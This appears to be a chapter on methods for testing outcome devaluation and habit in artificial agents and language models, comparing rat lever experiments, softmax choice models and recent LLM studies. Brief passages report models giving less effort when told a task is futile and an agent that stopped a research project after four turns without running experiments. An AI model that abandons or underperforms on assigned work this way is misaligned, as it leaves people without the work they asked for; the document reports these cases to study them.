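A language model can put less effort into a task without any change to its weights. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages before a wide range of tasks and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. One message told the model that the task was futile and there was no point in trying hard, and another described the task as meaningless. Both led to shorter answers, which another language model rated lower for effort and overall performance. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided the one described as futile.

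The messages had nothing to do with the content of the tasks, so the fall was general in the relevant sense. "Motivation" may not be the right word for what fell, because a model told that there is no point in trying hard may simply be doing what the message suggests. The distinction makes little difference to a devaluation test. An agent might likewise take "Chests no longer give any reward" as a hint that the whole exercise is pointless, and put less effort into everything.

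Some agents stop without any such hint. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it announced that it was stopping, having written down a hypothesis but run no experiments. If such agents stop early in some runs of every condition, a small difference between conditions in how often they stop could be mistaken for a devaluation effect.

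Agents can also misjudge whether a task is worth continuing. *BAGEN* (2026) ended each run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed. This cut the text generated in failed runs by 28% to 64%, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of these false alarms, at 6.6%.

For questionnaires and coded actions, Schulz and Scheuber recommend reporting refusals and off-task responses separately for each condition, then recalculating the difference from the remaining responses. In a devaluation test, leaving out the runs in which the agent stopped would hide part of the effect if it stopped because the only thing it wanted had become worthless. The experimenter should report the difference with and without those runs, and check whether the agent also stops more often in tasks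 unrelated to the devalued outcome.

### Separating lost ability from lost motivation

Loss of ability can produce almost the same counts as loss of motivation. Suppose the toy agent still values X and Y at 1 but now fails in 40% of its attempts at either action. It completes A with probability 0.47 × 0.6 = 0.28, and B likewise, close to the 0.29 found after the general drop in value. But the unmotivated agent waits in 43% of its choices, while the damaged one waits in only 6% and makes failed attempts in another 38%. An experimenter can detect this difference by recording attempts as well as successes, if attempts are visible. They may not be. For example, a network that misreads the maze may wander in a way that looks like indifference.

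It also helps to test the agent on an unrelated task that needs the same skills and still gives its usual reward, such as steering to gems in a maze without keys or chests. Another test is to restore the outcome's value through the channel that lowered it, for instance by making chests valuable again in rooms without keys. Key-collecting should then recover if the devaluation worked as intended or caused a general loss of motivation, but not if it damaged the agent's ability.

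| Cause of the fall in key-collecting | Unrelated task | After chests regain their value |
|---|---|---|
| Chests are worth less to the agent | Unchanged | Recovers |
| The agent is less motivated in general | Worse | Recovers if the chests' lower value was the cause |
| The agent has lost ability | Worse if the task uses that ability | Stays low |

Further training in the maze rooms might repair the agent's steering as well as restore the chests' value, so lost ability would look like lost motivation. Loading the old weights would not separate the two, because it undoes every change at once. The value may also fail to return because the agent has become worse at learning. Schulz and Scheuber accept either intact unrelated abilities or intact learning of an unrelated task as evidence against general damage. An experimenter whose test relies on restoring a value should check both.

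Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to put a number on the difference. They test a model on the parts of a task separately, estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compute

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's actual average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the estimated result with full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The distinction matters in practice: most of the models they tested could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was their only task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower.

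Suppose that in the maze an agent moving at random would collect 2 keys, an agent making full use of its abilities would collect 10, and the actual agent collects 6. Its score is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. After devaluation it collects 4. If separate tests of steering and key recognition show that it could still collect 10, its score has halved to 0.25, and it is using less of its ability. If they show that it could now collect only 6, its score is still 0.5, and the drop from 6 keys to 4 is due to lost ability.

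The formula depends on the agent trying its best in the separate tests. An agent with a general loss of motivation will do badly there too, and the calculation will then count its lack of effort as a lack of ability. Schulz and Scheuber describe a partial remedy from clinical neuropsychology that works for knowledge but not for steering, a recognition test with two possible answers. Someone who has forgotten the answers should score about 50%, and a score far below that is hard to reach without knowing them. If a language model answers many such questions about the use of a key and gets nearly all of them wrong, it probably still knows the right use.

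## Devaluing one outcome and testing by choice

To separate the effect of an outcome's lower value from a general drop in motivation or ability, animal researchers train two actions that earn different outcomes, such as two foods, and then devalue only one. Nausea, a full stomach or an unfamiliar chamber should weaken both actions about equally. An animal that works less for the devalued food but keeps working for the other must know which action earns which food and what each food is now worth.

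### The procedure in one rat experiment

*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical version in detail. The experimenters were studying how two parts of the brain cooperate, so every rat had small surgical lesions and there was no intact group for comparison. Of 48 rats, 15 had misplaced or insufficient lesions and dropped out of the analysis. The rest went through the following steps:

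1. Over ten daily sessions, the rats learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. The levers appeared one at a time, twice each per session, and stayed until the rat had earned 20 pellets or ten minutes had passed. At first every press paid. In the last three sessions each press paid with a probability of one in twenty.
2. The day after training, each rat spent an hour in a feeding cage with 15 g of one of the two foods.
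3. Immediately afterwards, the rat had ten minutes in the lever chamber with both levers present and no pellets.
4. The rat then went back to the feeding cage, where it had free access to 10 g of each food for ten minutes.
5. The experimenters repeated the feeding and both tests with the other food.

The experimenters expressed pressing as a percentage of the rate on each lever in the last training session, because some rats press faster than others. In both experiments, the rats strongly preferred the lever for the food they had not just eaten (F(1,12) = 37.8 with 14 rats, F(1,17) = 29.2 with 19 rats, p < 0.0001 in each). They also ate less of the food they had filled up on (F(1,12) = 16.5 and F(1,17) = 39.5). In the first experiment, one lesion group ate an average of 9.9 g in the hour of feeding and the other 5.5 g, but their preferences between the levers did not differ.

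Rats may already favour the left lever, or like sucrose more than grain. If the left lever earned grain for every rat and the experimenters devalued only grain, a rat that simply preferred the right lever would seem to show a devaluation effect. The experimenters therefore counterbalanced the design. Some rats earned grain with the left lever and others with the right. Half of each group filled up on grain before their first test and the other half on sucrose, and each rat was later tested with the other food devalued. A bias towards one lever or one food then adds to the apparent effect in some tests and subtracts from it in others.

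A weakness of the second test is that the rat has already spent ten minutes pressing without reward. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* retrained its rats between the two tests, and *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats* used tests of only five minutes, 48 hours apart.

### Origins of the design, and the choice between satiety and illness

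The design goes back to Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, and to a companion paper from the same year. Eder and Dignath describe the classic form of the experiment. In extensive training, rats learned two actions, each for its own food. The experimenters then paired one food with a toxin and let the rats choose between the actions in extinction. The rats cut back specifically on the action that had earned the poisoned food. If reward only strengthened a link between a situation and a response, as an older view held, the rats would have stored nothing about the food itself and could not have known which action to give up.

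Satiety takes an hour and wears off, so the experimenter can devalue each food in turn in the same animal. An aversion lasts, so a rat that has been sick after both foods has no valued food left to choose. Devaluing a food with illness also takes longer, and the delay can make the results hard to interpret. In some experiments, researchers tried to weaken rats' knowledge of what a response earned, for instance by extinction, and then devalued the outcome. The rats still made the response less, so the knowledge seemed to have survived. But the devaluation took several days, and Rescorla (1996) pointed out in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* that the knowledge might have weakened and then recovered in that time.

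An experimenter can devalue an outcome for an artificial agent through further training or by changing a number in the agent's input. Further training resembles illness because it is slow and leaves a lasting change in the weights. Changing the input resembles satiety because it takes effect at once and the experimenter can undo it.

### A measure that cancels what the two actions share

In the toy agent, devaluing Y alone by 0.6 has the same effect as devaluing X alone, with A and B exchanged. The last column of this table gives the log-odds of A over B, which is the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B).

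| What has changed | A | B | Waiting | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0 |
| X loses 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.11 | −2.4 |
| Y loses 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 | +2.4 |
| X and Y both lose 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0 |

The log-odds are convenient because the softmax rule divides the weights of A and B by the same sum. In the ratio this sum cancels, and with it the value of waiting:

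log [P(A) / P(B)] = β · (Q(A) − Q(B)).

Let d be the amount by which devaluation lowers the worth of an outcome. The log-odds are then

after devaluing X: β · (Q(A) − d − Q(B))

after devaluing Y: β · (Q(A) − Q(B) + d).

The measure D is the log-odds after devaluing X minus the log-odds after devaluing Y:

D = −2 · β · d.

For the toy agent, D = −2 × 4 × 0.6 = −4.8. For a model-free agent with learning switched off, neither stored value changes, so D is zero. D is also zero if both treatments only make the agent less willing to work, because an equal drop in Q(A) and Q(B) cancels in Q(A) − Q(B). The same is true of an agent that fails in 40% of its attempts at either action, because both probabilities shrink by the same factor.

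Subtracting one test from the other also removes a standing preference. Suppose Y is worth 1.2 instead of 1, so the agent prefers B from the start. Devaluing X then gives log-odds of −3.2, and devaluing Y gives +1.6. The first test alone would overestimate the effect and the second would underestimate it, but the difference is still −4.8.

A disturbance that flattens all preferences equally in both tests moves D toward zero but doesn't create a false effect. In the earlier example of unfamiliar cues, β × value fell to a quarter of its size, so D would go from −4.8 to −1.2. If the disturbance differs between the tests, D can be nonzero even when neither outcome's value has changed. Suppose X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.5 throughout. If the treatment meant for X confuses the agent so that β drops to 1, and the treatment meant for Y leaves β at 4, the log-odds are 0.5 in one test and 2 in the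 other, and D is −1.5. If X and Y had equal values, the log-odds would be zero at any β, which is the best reason for making the two outcomes equally rewarding during training.

D also doesn't cancel damage specific to one action. If the treatment for X halves the agent's success rate at A, and the treatment for Y halves its success rate at B, D is 2 × log(0.5) = −1.4 even though the agent values both outcomes as much as before. The sham changes and ability tests described earlier are therefore still necessary.

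The size of D depends on both β and the fall in worth. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* used the softmax rule with β = 5 to simulate rats in a maze, and at that β the same drop of 0.6 would give D = −6. A larger D in one agent than in another is therefore not enough to show that the first cares more about the outcome, since it may only choose less randomly.

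A choice test also makes the effect easier to see than two separate tests with one lever each. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, rats drank their fill of one liquid and then had nine minutes with a single lever. They pressed the devalued lever less only in the first three minutes (p = 0.042), and the difference over the whole test was not significant (p = 0.074). The effect was smaller than in the same researchers' choice test. The researchers suggested that a choice test is more sensitive to differences in value and that the responses compete in it.

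The toy agent behaves similarly. When its only options are A and waiting, devaluing X lowers its probability of choosing A by 0.48. In the choice test, the probabilities of the devalued and valued actions differ by 0.74, because most of the probability A loses goes to B.

### Checking the outcome's worth by direct choice

The consumption test measures whether the devaluation worked, without involving the trained action. If a rat still eats the supposedly devalued food as readily as the other, its pressing is not evidence about habits. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an earlier study from the same laboratory as the model experiment, offered the foods one after the other for 15 minutes each, in counterbalanced order. The model experiment offered both at once. This seems preferable, because a rat offered the foods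 in turn is fuller when it gets the second, and a mild preference shows up more clearly when the rat has to choose.

The location of the consumption test also matters, because an aversion learned in one place may not carry over to another. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats acquired an aversion to their pellets or sucrose in the home cage and then kept pressing the lever at the usual rate. When the experimenters offered the food in the lever chamber, these rats ate much less of it than the control rats (F(1,19) = 77.92), so their continued pressing was not due to the aversion being limited to the home cage.

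In one part of the model experiment, the consumption test prevents a wrong conclusion. After the earlier tests, the experimenters swapped the foods earned by the two levers, trained the rats for five more sessions, and devalued each food again. In the second experiment, rats whose lesions cut the connection between part of the frontal cortex and a small region of the thalamus now pressed both levers about equally. The comparison rats, with equally large lesions that left the connection usable, still preferred the lever for the valued food (F(1,8) = 11.3, p = 0.0099).

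The first group had pressed for the right food before the swap, cut back on both levers in the choice test, and clearly favoured the valued food in the consumption test (F(1,9) = 117.3). These results count against calling the group habitual. The researchers concluded that these rats could not keep the old and new pairings of lever and food apart, or had not finished learning the new ones. If the rats had failed to notice the swap, they would have avoided the lever that used to earn the devalued food, and D would have been positive.

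### The same design for an artificial agent

To apply the design to the maze game, the experimenter needs two kinds of key and two kinds of chest. Suppose round keys open red chests and square keys open blue ones. The outcomes must look different to the agent. If it received only a reward of 1 whichever chest it opened, the experimenter could not devalue one outcome without devaluing the other. But the keys should not resemble their chests. If red keys opened red chests, an agent that had learned to expect nothing from red chests might avoid everything red. Its D would then be strongly negative even if it did not know what keys were for.

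During training, both chests give the same reward, appear equally often and are equally hard to reach. Before devaluation, the agent should pick up both kinds of key about equally often. If it does not, the experimenter should find out why before going on. A network can settle on one of two equally good options early in training and hardly ever try the other.

The experimenter then saves the trained agent and makes at least three copies of it. One copy trains further in rooms where unlocked red chests give nothing and unlocked blue chests give the usual reward. A second copy trains with the colours reversed. A third trains for the same number of steps in the same rooms, but both chests give their usual reward. The experimenter calculates D from the first two copies. The third copy shows the effect of further training alone, and whether a negative D came from fewer round keys, more square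 keys or both.

Copying only the weights may not be enough to match two agents. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the training procedure's running statistics, and any store of past experience that it replays, also carry over between training steps. Neither affects what the agent does at a given moment, but both affect how the next update changes it. If one copy started further training with fresh statistics and the other with the old ones, they might learn the chests' new worth at different speeds. For a language model that learns of the devaluation from its prompt, matched copies are separate conversations with the same weights.

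The weights stay frozen during the test, but some networks also carry a memory from one step to the next, which lets them adjust to missing rewards within an episode. The experimenter should clear this memory before each test episode and end the episode when the agent picks up its first key. The agent then never reaches a chest, and each episode yields one choice. Placing a round and a square key at equal distances from the agent, and also using the mirror image of each maze, prevents either key from gaining an advantage by being nearer or further to the left.

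Because the copies are separate, the order of tests does not matter. Testing one copy with red chests devalued cannot affect the test of another with blue chests devalued, whereas a rat brings its experience of the first test to the second. Using separate copies also avoids the problem of lasting aversions, because the experimenter can make each color of chest permanently worthless in a different copy.

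Suppose each devalued copy plays 100 test episodes, choosing one key 7 times, the other 82 times and neither 11 times, and the two copies prefer opposite keys. The log-odds are log(7/82) = −2.46 in one copy and +2.46 in the other, so D is −4.92. Its standard error is about 0.56 if the episodes are independent. If an agent never picks one of the keys, the log-odds are undefined, and statisticians usually add 0.5 to every count.

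This error applies to only one trained network. Another network trained in the same way from different random starting weights may have a very different D, and running more episodes with the first network will not reveal that variation. The experimenter should train perhaps twenty networks, calculate one D for each, and treat the networks as the subjects of the experiment. For half of them, round keys should open blue chests and square keys red ones. Otherwise, a tendency to confuse red chests with round keys would distort every D in the same direction.

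In the consumption test, each devalued copy starts midway between an unlocked red chest and an unlocked blue one, again with frozen weights, and the experimenter records which it opens first. If it opens the worthless chest first as often as the other, the devaluation has not affected the agent's behaviour, so a D of zero is not evidence of habit.

Many simulations have only one outcome. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), a network first learned to choose between a "lever press" that gave a reward of 1 half of the time and "leisure" that always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, it went through 750 more in which pressing was never rewarded, and the experimenters measured how often it still pressed. They wanted to know how training affects the response to a lever that stops giving rewards, so they didn't need a devaluation test. But if someone devalued the lever's reward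 in this task, a network that had merely begun to choose at random would also press less.

### An audit of a simulated devaluation

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated a robot with a camera that learns to leave a T-shaped maze by one of two exits. A neural network controls the robot's movements using a variable that Han and colleagues call the intention, which it computes in two ways. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot has seen. To find the goal-directed intention, the network searches for one that it predicts will lead to a view matching a goal picture.

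The robot acts on a weighted average of its habitual and goal-directed intentions. Each intention's weight is 1 divided by its variance, so the more certain one has more influence. If the habitual intention has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the goal-directed one a standard deviation of 1, the weights are 4 and 1, and the habitual intention gets 80% of the total weight. As training went on, the habitual intention became more certain and had more influence on the robot's behaviour.

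In the devaluation experiment, the left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500 during training, which lasted 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Then the left exit stopped giving a reward. In the next two trials, robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched to the right exit significantly more often than before. The shift was less obvious in robots trained for longer. Han and colleagues compare this with the finding that extensively trained animals keep working for a devalued outcome.

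The same paper contains a test of how well the robot pursues new goals, which meets several requirements that the devaluation experiment does not.

| Requirement | Devaluation experiment | Test with new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the agent can tell apart | Yes | Yes |
| Equal reward in training | No (1,000 and 500) | Yes |
| Each outcome devalued in turn | No, only the left exit | No devaluation |
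| Comparison | The same robots' last two trials before devaluation | The same robots acting purely from habit |
| Weights frozen at test | No, one update every 5 steps | Yes |
| Number of networks | 50 per training length | 12 |

The ongoing learning probably matters least. A trial lasts at most 60 steps, so the two scored trials allow no more than 24 updates. Learning from an exit that is no longer rewarded would push the robots to the right, so it could not explain why the most heavily trained ones stayed on the left.

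A larger problem is how the robots receive the devaluation. They pursue a picture taken from the place with the highest remembered reward. When the left exit loses its reward, the experimenters replace the left-exit picture with a right-exit one. A robot that turns right is following the new picture and does not have to infer anything from the left exit's lower worth. A matched copy of the robot could show how much this matters. If it received the right-exit picture while the left exit still gave a reward of 1,000, it should turn right just as often in its first trial, before it has collected any reward. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a habit resists a newly supplied goal, rather than how sensitive the robot is to an outcome's worth.

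With unequal rewards, the robots ran to the left exit on nearly every trial by the end of training. Han and colleagues trained the networks on recent experience, so a robot with 320,000 steps of training may have had few recent examples of the right-hand side of the maze. It might have lost some of its ability to predict what it would see there or to work out how to reach it. If so, its persistence in going left would partly reflect forgetting. Testing a frozen copy that starts near the right exit, with the right-exit picture as its goal, would help to settle this.

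Unequal rewards also make the reverse test uninformative. If the right exit lost its reward, a robot that never goes there could not go there less often. Without that test, a network that became more erratic after the change could appear to have responded to devaluation, because it would reach the left exit less often and the right exit more often.

Han and colleagues also treat the two trials from each of 50 networks as 100 separate observations in their statistical test. Two trials by the same network are likely to be similar, so this overstates the evidence. Using a single number for each network would be safer.

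The setting of the new-goal test would fix most of this. Robots in that test were trained with equal rewards and learned to use both exits. With their weights frozen, they reached goals on either side, and even goals such as seeing more red, with a high success rate. An experimenter could make two copies of such a robot, remove the reward of the left exit for one and of the right exit for the other, and calculate D from their first choices. However, these robots would have practised both routes, so they might never develop the strong habit that the experiment was supposed to study.

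### When the control prevents the habit

In 2004 Holland found that extended training on one lever for one food made rats' pressing insensitive to devaluation, while rats trained with two actions and two foods remained sensitive. Kosaki and Dickinson reported a similar contrast in 2010. Eder and Dignath list training on a single response among the conditions that favour habits, together with overtraining and schedules in which reward depends on elapsed time. In their original experiments, Rescorla and Colwill had already found that extensive training did not remove the effect of devaluation. An experimenter who adds a second action and outcome to rule out general effects may therefore find goal-directed behaviour that would have been a habit without them.

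Having two actions available is not sufficient to prevent habits. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats gave a different response to each of two signals for the same kind of pellet, and devaluation had no detectable effect. Rats may stay goal-directed because their actions have different outcomes, or because they regularly choose between actions. In this task, each signal indicated which response to make, so the rats did not have to choose.

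Whether artificial agents behave this way probably depends on how they learn. A simple model-free agent cannot look up the outcome, however many actions it trains on. Training with several goals is more likely to matter for an agent that receives its current goal as an input, because the network can ignore that input if the goal never varies but has to use it if the goal varies often.

Researchers can test whether a second outcome changes an agent's sensitivity to devaluation by training the same kind of agent, for the same number of steps, on one-outcome and two-outcome versions of a task. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes two such versions, modelled on the rat experiments of Holland and of Killcross and Coutureau. In one, the simulated agent gets food by pressing a lever and then entering the food magazine. The other adds a chain, and pulling it before entering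 the magazine yields a different reward of equal value.

When the habit under study needs training on a single action, an experimenter can keep the two outcomes and drop the second action. The agent works for X with action A and receives Y free, at times unrelated to its actions. One copy of the agent then learns that X is worthless, and another learns that Y is. Both copies are exposed to any general disturbance that devaluation causes, but only devaluing X gives the agent a reason to stop doing A. If the toy agent can only do A or wait, the two copies differ by −2.4 in the log-odds of A over waiting, which is −β · d and half the size of D.

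This version is more vulnerable to confounds than the choice test. If X and Y disturb the agent to different degrees, the two copies will differ in how often they wait, which will look like an effect of value. In the maze, the experimenter would have to match the two chests and measure each copy's general activity, for instance by timing how fast it reaches the exit of an empty maze.

A clearly negative D, from an agent that passes the consumption test and the checks for specific damage, shows that the agent's choice of keys depends on what the chests are worth, but neither version shows how the agent makes that choice. It could have planned a route from key to chest or used a successor representation, which Carvalho and colleagues note would also respond to a change in reward.

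## Exploration and the rule that turns values into actions

A devaluation test shows what an agent chooses, but not how much it values each option. The agent's rule for turning values into choices determines how much it explores, meaning how often it picks an option other than the one it values most. If the agent starts to explore more, its choices change even though its values have not, which can look like a devaluation effect. If it never explores, an outcome can lose much of its value without changing what the agent does.

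### Four rules

A greedy agent always takes the option with the highest value. An epsilon-greedy agent usually does the same, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the options. The toy agent instead uses a softmax rule, so its choice probabilities change gradually with the values.

An entropy-regularized agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. It chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

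Σ π(a) · Q(a) + α · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a).

The entropy H is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when it takes every option equally often, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus. For a single choice, the softmax rule with β = 1/α maximizes expected value plus this bonus. Suppose A is worth 1.0, B is worth 0.6 and α is 0.25. Always choosing A scores 1.0, choosing A and B equally often scores 0.97, and choosing A with the softmax probability of 0.83 scores 1.05.

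The table shows how often each kind of agent chooses A over B as the value of A falls and B stays at 0.6.

| Rule | A worth 1.0 | A worth 0.7 | A worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Softmax, β = 4 (or entropy-regularized, α = 0.25) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

### More random choices with the same values

Suppose a treatment meant to devalue X only makes a softmax agent's choices more random, lowering β from 4 to 1 while the value of A stays at 1.0 and the value of B at 0.6. The log-odds of choosing A over B are β × 0.4, so they fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and the share of A drops from 0.83 to 0.60. If β had stayed at 4 and the value of A had fallen to 0.7, the share would be the same, because 4 × 0.1 is also 0.4. The experimenter cannot distinguish the two explanations using only choices between A and B in this one test, no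 matter how many are recorded.

Devaluing each outcome in turn separates a change in β from a change in value. If the treatment for Y also lowers β to 1 and changes no values, the share of B, the supposedly devalued action, rises from 0.17 to 0.40. The devalued action's share fell by 0.23 in the first test and rose by 0.23 in the second, so the shifts cancel and the measure D from the previous section is zero. If each treatment had instead lowered its outcome's value by 0.3, the share of B would have fallen to 0.06 in the second test, and D would be −2.4.

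With an entropy bonus, devaluation training can make an agent more random. In a room that contains only worthless chests, no action earns a reward, so the agent can gain only the bonus, and further training pushes it towards taking every action equally often. If this randomness carries over to the test mazes, the agent collects fewer keys, whatever its reason for collecting them. A matched copy trained with rewarded chests does not become more random in this way, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. The rooms with one worthless and one rewarded chest, described in the previous section, avoid this problem because choosing the right chest still earns a reward.

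### A fall in value that leaves choices unchanged

If the value of A falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and B is worth 0.6, a greedy agent still always chooses A. An experimenter would see perfect persistence and might call it a habit, although the agent compares the current values of A and B at every choice. An epsilon-greedy agent's choice rates would not change either. Partial devaluation is common in animals, and an artificial agent may also learn only part of a chest's drop in value.

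Once A's value drops below 0.6, the greedy agent switches entirely to B, so the change in its behaviour is a poor measure of the change in value. Giving both outcomes equal value during training makes the test more sensitive, because even a small drop in the value of one then makes the agent choose the other. Devaluing the outcome completely also helps if the alternative has some value.

### What agents do when rewards stop

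Withholding rewards in an extinction test can itself provoke exploration. Animals typically vary their behavior more when a response stops being rewarded. A rat may press the lever harder, press it in a different way, or try something else in the chamber. Some of this activity may involve the lever for the devalued food, and some may replace pressing altogether.

Artificial agents can learn to do the same. Suppose a network with memory trains in mazes where the rewarded exit changes from time to time. Training will reinforce trying the other exit after a missing reward, because that strategy works well in these mazes. The network can then use it even with frozen weights, unless the experimenter ends each test episode before a reward is due.

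Language models differ widely in how readily they switch after a loss. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between two planets, each of which could bring a gain or a loss of 100 coins. At any time, the chance of a gain was either 80% on one planet and 20% on the other, or 50% on both. The odds changed without warning once the model had chosen a target planet, normally the better one, in 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if it had not. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials in which the odds changed in a fixed order, and another 200 in which the order was random. The table gives the random-order results, with human data for reference.

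| Agent | Switches after a loss | Choices before leaving the old best option | Gains in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

The figures in the second column need careful interpretation. The odds stayed constant for at most 16 trials, so DeepSeek's average of 27.4 must include choices made after they had changed again. By then, the old option may once more have been the best. Choosing the same option after a loss is not always a mistake either, since even the better planet lost 20% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash switched less than half as often as people did but gained almost as much.

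These rates affect how long a real devaluation effect lasts in extinction, where every choice goes unrewarded. Take a softmax agent with β = 4 for which X is now worthless and Y is worth 1. On its first choice it picks B with probability 0.98. If it then switches options after each missing reward with probability s, the probability of B after t unrewarded choices is

0.5 + 0.48 · (1 − 2s)^t.

By the fourth choice (t = 3), an agent that switches as often as people did would pick B with probability 0.50, one like Gemini-3-Flash with 0.59, and one like DeepSeek with 0.88. Although all three began with the same preference, the one that explores most would look least sensitive to devaluation if the test counted every choice. The calculation assumes that agents respond to a missing reward as they do to a loss, and that a run of missing rewards does not make them switch more. Scoring only the first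 choice, as in the key test described earlier, avoids the problem.

Results from other tasks suggest that language models are not always rigid. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek outperformed people on a card-sorting task whose rule changed without notice. Feedback in card sorting is normally reliable, so an error is much better evidence of a rule change than a single loss in the planet task. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), some models reversed their responses to a whole situation after one error. The researchers selected these sessions by the model's performance on the next trial, so the result shows that such rapid switching happens but not how common it is.

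### Checking whether an outcome has recovered its worth

An agent may also return to action A after its outcome X has been devalued, because X might have regained its worth. This is sensible when values fluctuate, but an experimenter could mistake it for a habit. An agent that is checking should try A only occasionally, stop again if the result is poor, and become more likely to try A the longer it has gone without doing so. Habitual choices should not depend on when the agent last checked. With a language model, the experimenter can also state that X will never regain its worth, which removes the reason for checking but should leave a habit in place.

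Models vary too much for an experimenter to assume a standard rate of checking. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), Wang, Ward and Zhang had three models choose between a planet that rewarded them 75% of the time and one that rewarded them 25% of the time. At the least random setting, DeepSeek switched after only 2% of its unrewarded choices, and GPT-4.1 after 10%. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in a task where models had a limited number of noisy measurements to find a good candidate. Three of five models re-tested candidates far more than any scripted strategy did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often settled on a candidate after a single measurement. These models were re-testing candidates that might be good, so they might treat a devalued option differently.

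Further training can change how much an agent explores. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore text environments without a task and measured the share of checkpoints they discovered. Reinforcement learning on tasks cut this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A copy given devaluation training may therefore explore less than the original agent, which is another reason to compare it with an equally trained copy.

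### Tool choice after a hidden change

A control in which nothing changes can reverse the interpretation of a result. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave language-model agents three groups of interchangeable tools for finding meeting times. Only one group worked at a time, and the agents had to discover which from whether their calls succeeded. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved each session and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. Each model completed 16 such sets of runs.

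The score is the share of calls that went to the working group after turn 15, multiplied by the share after turn 40.

| Model | B keeps working | Back to A | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

gpt-5.5 scored 0.27 after the return to A and 0.28 when nothing changed (first column), so the 0.27 is not evidence of a failure to adapt. The model habitually called several groups at once, including the one that worked, and completed the task in nearly every turn of both conditions. The return to A halved deepseek-v4-pro's score (p = 0.0006).

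This test changed which tool led to success but not how much success was worth, so it tests transition revaluation, with the agent learning from feedback. It is still informative about extinction, because calls that had been succeeding suddenly began to fail. In one logged run, mimo-v2.5 went from making three calls to groups A and B to making eight when C became the group that worked, and it never tried C. In another, deepseek-v4-pro noted that all its calls had failed, took a meeting time from a supporting tool, and carried on with group A. In a third run, the same model had an added instruction to switch groups after any failure. It tried all three groups within one turn and then used only C. An experimenter counting calls to the old tools, as in an extinction test, would see a surge in the first run and no change in the second.

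Ye also points out that returning to an old tool counts as perseveration only if the agent had settled on it. Just before the change at turn 40, at least 80% of calls went to B in 12 of 16 deepseek-v4-pro runs, but in only 2 of 16 gpt-5.5 runs. A devaluation test needs the same check, because an agent that never came to prefer A during training cannot persist in choosing it.

The added instruction raised gpt-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but barely helped the other two models. An earlier version of *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* also tested an instruction to vary the tools. Given that instruction, the agent used about twice as many different tools as when it was told to switch after failures, but it did not consistently make more correct calls. A devaluation message that also suggests trying something new could likewise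 change an agent's exploration without affecting how it values the outcome.

### Measuring exploration from actions alone

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, offer a way to detect such a change when an agent's values can't be measured. Their agents moved through grid maps, discovering locations and completing tasks in the required order. At each step, the researchers identified the destinations that could be useful, which were unseen squares and known tasks that were ready to complete. They counted a move as an error if it brought the agent no closer to any of these, or if it retraced the agent's path more than reasonable backtracking would require. They called it an exploration error if the agent should have been looking for something new, an exploitation error if it should have been using what it knew, and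 both if either would have been acceptable.

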